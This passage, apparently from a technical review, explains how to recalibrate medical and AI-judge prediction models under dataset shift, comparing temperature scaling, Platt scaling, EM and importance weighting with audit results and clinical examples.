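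Platt scaling corrects a model's predictions by fitting an intercept and a slope together, using the same regression that measured calibration in the previous section. Fitting the slope as well as the intercept can do more harm than good in a small sample, such as the one with 25 cases of pneumonitis, where the slope was very uncertain.

In a softmax model with three or more classes, temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher top probability. If one image has logits of 1, 0 and 0 and another has 5, 4.7 and 0, their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.572. With $T=2$, they become 0.45 and 0.51.

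Isotonic regression chooses the non-decreasing function $g$ that minimises $\sum_i(y_i-g(p_i))^2$. It could correct a curve like that of the heart attack model, which was wrong only at high risks, but it overfits small samples. Suppose five films score 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and those at 0.6 and 0.9 show a pneumothorax. Isotonic regression changes the scores to 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Tying the misordered pair raises the AUROC on these films, but the new score of 0 is based on only two films and the new score of 1 on only one.

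Refitting is the main remedy when the ranking is poor. For a model with a few inputs, this means re-estimating their weights, and for an image network it means training a new linear probe or fine-tuning further. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, notes that when a model still ranks well, simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much as a more complex revision. *Learning from drops*, which covers cancer models based on blood samples, recommends fuller revision when the predictors relate to the outcome differently in the target. As with fine-tuning, hospital B needs separate labelled cases to test the refitted model.

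### Estimating the new prevalence with EM

Without target labels, every correction depends on an assumption about the shift. Under label shift, the prior-odds formula corrects every score once hospital B knows its own prevalence. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating that prevalence from unlabelled cases with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe as two alternating steps. Let $\pi_{s,k}$ be the share of class $k$ in the source and $\pi_k$ the current estimate of its share in the target. The first step corrects each case's source probabilities $p_s$ for the current estimate:

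$$p(k\mid x_i)=\frac{(\pi_k/\pi_{s,k})\,p_s(k\mid x_i)}{\sum_j(\pi_j/\pi_{s,j})\,p_s(j\mid x_i)}.$$

The second step averages the corrected probabilities over the $N$ target cases to get a new estimate:

$$\pi_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(k\mid x_i).$$

In the earlier example of a shadow on the film, 20% of hospital A's patients were ill, and the model gave films with the shadow a 0.67 probability of illness and the rest 0.05. At hospital B, 45% of films have the shadow. The estimated prevalence starts at 20%, rises to 33%, 41%, 46% and 48%, and settles at 50%, which is correct under label shift.

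If the shift is covariate instead, the true prevalence is 33% and the original scores are already correct. EM would still estimate a prevalence of 50% and raise the two scores to 0.89 and 0.18, introducing a calibration error of 0.17.

EM also needs source probabilities that are correct for every class, not just the most likely one. If the model had given 0.99 and 0.01 to the two kinds of film, the estimate would have settled at 47%. Zhang and colleagues propose a method with a weaker requirement. It counts the classes among the most confident predictions, then updates the estimated shares one case at a time. It estimated class shares better than EM on two datasets of small images, but only under artificial label shift.

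### Importance weighting and its successors

Covariate shift calls for a different correction, based on the same weights as the multicalibration argument, $w(x)=P_t(x)/P_s(x)$. For any recalibration function $g$ and loss $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(g(S),Y)]=\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)].$$

Hospital B could therefore fit $a$, $b$ or $T$ on hospital A's labelled films, weighted by $w$, and get the same answer as with its own labels. Besides covariate shift, the identity requires overlap, meaning that every kind of film at B also occurs at A.

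The weights usually come from a classifier trained to tell the two hospitals' films apart. If it sees equal numbers from each and gives a film from A a probability $c$ of coming from B, the film's weight is $c/(1-c)$. A film with $c=0.9$ counts nine times. A few large weights can leave very little usable data, which the effective sample size measures:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

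If 99 films have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the 100 films provide about as much information as four equally weighted films.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) tried to control this problem in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, after noticing that unsupervised domain adaptation raised accuracy on the target but worsened ECE. Their method, TransCal, chooses the temperature that minimises a weighted ECE on source validation data. It replaces each weight $w$ with $w^\lambda$ and fits $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, together with the temperature. At $\lambda=0.5$, a weight of 100 shrinks to 10. TransCal also cancels some of the remaining noise by using the fact that the weights should average one.

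In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove that calibration under covariate shift doesn't require the whole input distribution to match. A score $s$ keeps its meaning exactly when the cases that share it have the same average true risk in both domains:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid S=s]=\mathbb{E}_t[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid S=s].$$

So the earlier score of 0.8, which women and men with different risks share, stays calibrated if men make up the same proportion of the patients who receive it at both hospitals, however much the films differ in other ways.

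To use this condition, Dong and colleagues add a second head that estimates each case's true class probabilities. They group cases by score and, within each group, penalise any difference between the source and target averages of those estimates. The penalty applies during training, so the method can change the ranking as well as the probabilities. The table gives ECE for LeNet-5, a small network trained on two collections of digits with a third as its target. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

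| Target | No correction | Source temperature | TransCal | Expectation consistency | Calibration with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| USPS | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.218 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.215 | 0.010 |

Expectation consistency removed about two-thirds of the calibration error, whereas TransCal hardly helped. The remaining ECE of 0.215 is still far too high to rely on the probabilities, and recalibrating with target labels reduced the ECE to 0.010. The second head learns its class probabilities from source labels, so its estimates are least reliable for the target images that differ most from the source.

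### An audit of 13 AI judges

Afrin and Shihab compared many of these corrections in their audit of language models that grade answers. Each judge was given a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and output a number from 0 to 1 for how correct that model's answer was. The answers came from eight domains, including school mathematics, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions, with 40 answers in each.

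The 448 primary transfers covered every ordered pair of domains for each of eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224 transfers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. The original eight judges then graded a second model's answers, which added another 448, for a total of 1,176.

In each transfer, the source corrections used 24 labelled answers from one domain, and the test used 24 answers from another. Another 16 labelled answers from the target domain were available for fitting target corrections. The table covers the 448 primary transfers.

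| Correction | Mean Brier score | Mean ECE | Transfers with a worse Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Source temperature | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Source Platt scaling | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Source isotonic regression | 0.336 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature from the seven other domains | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Importance-weighted Platt scaling | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
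| EM prevalence correction | 0.437 | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature from 16 target labels | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from 16 target labels | 0.278 | 0.257 | 12% |

Source-fitted Platt scaling improved the average Brier score but made a third of the transfers worse, so an average gain did not reliably mean a gain on a particular target. The share of transfers that each method made worse is uncertain because the same eight judges and eight domains recur throughout. The 95% confidence intervals are 18% to 48% for source-fitted Platt scaling, 33% to 64% for EM, and 0% to 24% for temperature scaling on target labels.

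The best Brier score in the table, 0.243 with 16 target labels, is only slightly better than the 0.25 that would result from giving every answer a score of 0.5. The judges' original scores did much worse, at 0.414. Temperature scaling probably helped mainly by pulling overconfident scores towards 0.5.

Platt scaling depends more on the source domain than temperature scaling does, because its intercept reflects how often the source answers were right. Its slope was also hard to estimate when nearly all 24 source answers had the same label. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell below 0.01, which gave nearly every answer the same score. This is why average AUROC dropped from 0.611 to 0.588.

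Target labels kept their advantage when the second model supplied the answers. Temperature scaling on 16 target labels worsened 5% of transfers, compared with 24% for source Platt scaling and 59% for EM. Source Platt scaling was riskier for stronger judges. The judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters began with a Brier score of 0.299, and source Platt scaling worsened 55% of their transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling on target labels lowered the score by the same amount and worsened none of the 56 transfers. The audit included only one leading model, so these results only hint at a trend.

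Afrin and Shihab tested whether the difference in accuracy between two domains could predict when a correction would fail. The correlation between that difference and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling fitted on the source domain was 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 for the second model's answers. The judge's Brier score on the 16 labelled target answers predicted failure more reliably.

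### Why importance weighting changed nothing

Importance-weighted Platt scaling gave the same average results as the ordinary version. To find out whether the method or the data caused this, Afrin and Shihab built artificial domains with a known shift from the judges' records. In their strongest test, answers with scores below the median were right 75% of the time and answers above it 25% of the time. Most scores were high in the source and low in the target. The table gives mean Brier scores in the target.

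| Shift | Ordinary Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Correction with the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real domains | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

The estimated correction uses EM in the label shift row and importance weighting in every other row. Importance weighting recovered all the possible gain under strong covariate shift, so the code worked. The weighting had no effect under conditional shift, as expected from theory.

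On the real domains, the weights failed because source and target did not overlap enough. A classifier using only the words in the questions separated source from target almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. No mathematics question resembled a request for a summary, so there were no source cases worth weighting more heavily. After the usual trimming of extremes, the weights were nearly equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. A different representation of the questions might have revealed some overlap. A hospital can run the same check before it trusts weighted results. If a classifier separates the two hospitals' films perfectly, weighting can do little to help.

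EM helped when only the share of correct answers had changed, but it made results worse on the real domains, which must have differed in other ways too.

### A certificate of failure

Afrin and Shihab also derived a test that can prove a transferred correction is bad. Let $\hat\pi$ be the measured share of correct answers in a domain and $\hat\mu$ the mean corrected score. With 95% confidence, the target calibration error is at least

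$$L=|\hat\pi_t-\hat\pi_s|-|\hat\mu_t-\hat\mu_s|-|\hat\pi_s-\hat\mu_s|-4\epsilon_s-2\epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_t$ allow for sampling error. Suppose 80% of source answers are right and the mean source score is 0.80, but only 30% of target answers are right and the mean target score is 0.75. Accuracy has fallen by 0.50 and the scores by only 0.05, so the calibration error must be at least 0.45 before any allowance for sampling.

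That allowance makes the test very weak. With six candidate corrections and 16 labels in each domain, the allowance is 2.7, but a difference in accuracy can never exceed 1, so the certificate could not reject anything in the real audit. With 1,024 labels per domain, the allowance is still 0.33, which would leave a bound of 0.12 in the example.

On artificial populations with known errors, the certificate detected none of the corrections with calibration error above 0.10 when it had 256 or fewer labels, 2% of them with 512 labels, and 13% with 1,024. Its bound was never wrong, but passing the test is almost no evidence that a correction is well calibrated. Hospital B would do better to use its first labels to fit a correction.

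### Better probabilities and the same decisions

Afrin and Shihab tried one fixed decision rule, which accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, incurring a loss of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven domains raised the expected loss from 0.507 to 0.728. It pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%.

Calibration may still be useful for decisions, since the correction tested here came from other domains and often left the probabilities wrong. But even a correction that improves the probabilities can leave decisions unchanged. Temperature scaling had the best Brier score in the audit, but it keeps a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it could not have changed which answers this rule accepted. A hospital that acts at a threshold should compare net benefit as well as the Brier score before and after recalibration.

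### A few labels for each scanner

The audit's domains were small, its answers came from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and most of its judges were far from the best available. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, a study of blood-cell images, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) reached a similar conclusion about labels. They trained linear probes on 15 frozen image models to recognise five kinds of white blood cell. They trained the probes on one image collection and tested them on three others, which came from different laboratories and imaging equipment.

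ECE averaged 0.004 on the source and 0.348 on the targets. A temperature fitted on the source lowered the target ECE only to 0.315. The probes were already well calibrated on the source, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and changed little. Koyun's pathology probes were underconfident on the source, so their fitted temperatures enlarged the logits and often worsened calibration on the target.

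Temperature scaling with all the target labels reduced the error to 0.070. In a separate run, Sharma and Tapadiva measured how many labelled target images it took to achieve most of that reduction.

| Labelled target images | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.088 |
| 64 | 0.081 |
| All | 0.074 |

So few labels can be enough because temperature scaling fits only one number. The result would not carry over to fitting an intercept for a rare disease. If 5% of hospital B's films show a pneumothorax, there is a 44% chance that 16 random films include none. Temperature scaling also could not correct the probes' classifications. Their average F1 score across cell types fell by 34% to 72% between collections, and scaling lowered their confidence without changing which classifications were wrong.

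Sharma and Tapadiva also adjusted the features without using labels. The standard method rescales each feature using its mean and spread in the target batch. This helps when every cell type is equally common, but normal blood consists mostly of neutrophils, which dominate the averages. With realistic proportions, the adjustment lowered the F1 score by about 0.07. Their alternative gives each predicted cell type equal weight in the averages. It raised the mean F1 score in all 18 combinations of target and cell mix, and combining it with a source temperature cut ECE from 0.348 to 0.254. This is a useful gain without labels, although four labelled images improved calibration more.

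### Preparing for a shift before deployment

A developer who can't know which hospital will use a model can still choose a training and calibration procedure that tends to keep models calibrated in new settings. Roschewitz and colleagues compared such procedures in *Where Are We with Calibration Under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?* They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, using chest X-rays, mammograms, eye photographs, tissue slides and ordinary pictures.

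Fine-tuned foundation models kept their advantage over models trained from scratch no matter which correction was applied afterward. A further test of model size suggested that this advantage came from pretraining rather than from the models' larger size.

For a single classifier, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction was one fitted to source images mixed with photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks. About one unrelated image for every ten ordinary ones worked well, even for medical tasks. This is probably because fitting a correction to images the model cannot recognise lowers its confidence. With these images added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

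On several tasks, the gain came with worse calibration on the source. That may not matter to hospital B, which doesn't need good probabilities for A's patients. But if B's films closely resemble A's, the extra caution will make the model underconfident on B's films too.

Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration on both source and shifted data. Scaling each model's temperature before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while scaling the average gave better calibration on source data. If one model gives an unfamiliar film 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, so an ensemble already becomes less confident where its members disagree. This may be why adding texture photographs often made ensembles worse. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging, gave the best results overall.

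### The case against automatic recalibration

All these methods treat a mismatch between predictions and outcomes as an error in the model. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to correcting the mismatch before asking why it arose. Their example is a model of cancer recurrence that is miscalibrated at a second hospital because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If the second hospital's grading is unusual, a version recalibrated there will be worse for most other hospitals. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first one's grading, the recalibrated version will soon be wrong even at the second hospital.

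One prostate cancer model underestimated risk in later groups of patients. Doctors had moved from taking six tissue samples in a biopsy to taking twelve, which finds more cancers. The trial used to build the model had also recorded family history for everyone, whereas clinics tended to note only alarming cases. Another clinic can use these explanations to judge whether to expect the same problem, but it could not judge that from a new intercept alone.

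Recalibration can also carry errors in the records over to the predictions. Suppose 20% of a group of patients fall each year, but their clinic records only half of the falls. A model that correctly predicts 20% will appear to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, and recalibrating it to 10% could exclude these patients from a prevention programme.

Recalibration can also hide unequal care that accurate records would reveal. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of patients will die after an operation, but 10% of one group die because they wait longer for surgery. Raising the predictions for that group to 10% would make them correct, but it would also remove the gap between expected and actual deaths that might have led the hospital to shorten the wait. Swaminathan and colleagues make a related point about a heart disease model that researchers recalibrated for Chinese patients and for Indigenous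 Australians without asking why it had failed. They note that changing the intercept for such a population amounts to adding a coefficient for race.

One argument for recalibrating right away is that patients need usable probabilities before anyone has finished investigating why a model is miscalibrated. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a systematic review of models for people with type 2 diabetes, concludes that local recalibration "should be the rule, not the exception", because treatments and patients keep changing. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found that recalibration generally did no harm, even in a region where it may not have been necessary. This evidence concerns statistical performance against recorded outcomes, so it cannot rule out errors in the records.

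The two positions differ less than they seem to. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked into the causes, and they think even a partial explanation is useful. How long hospital B can wait to recalibrate depends on how much it trusts its outcome data. If the data are sound, a new intercept immediately gives doctors better-calibrated predictions, and B can keep the original scores so that the discrepancy stays visible. If the data are in doubt, B has no reliable outcomes to recalibrate to.

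A model of serious falls shows how hard the cause can be to find. In *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls*, Archer, Koshiaris and colleagues (2022) present this model, which is separate from eFalls and is meant for people who might need drugs for high blood pressure. They developed it on 1.8 million patients of English general practices that used one brand of record software, and tested it on 3.8 million patients of practices that used another.

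Archer and colleagues' model for predicting falls was miscalibrated even on its development data, so they recalibrated it there. On the second set of practices, the recalibrated model had a c-statistic of 0.833 but still predicted too few falls. Over ten years, patients had 1.84 times as many falls as it predicted, compared with 1.68 times for the original model. They nevertheless judged that recalibration had improved the calibration curve, because the errors were less extreme across the range where most predicted risks lay.

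The two groups of patients had similar ages and medical histories, so the team suspected a difference in how falls were recorded or coded. But the one-year predictions, which the team had not recalibrated, were too high, with about six times as many falls predicted as observed. More complete recording in the second set of practices could explain why the model predicted too few falls over ten years, but not why it predicted too many over one year. A practice could multiply the ten-year risks by 1.84, but it would not know whether it was correcting an error in the model or fitting the predictions to a peculiarity of the records. At the planned threshold of a 10% risk over ten years, both versions still had a higher net benefit than offering fall prevention to everyone or to no one.
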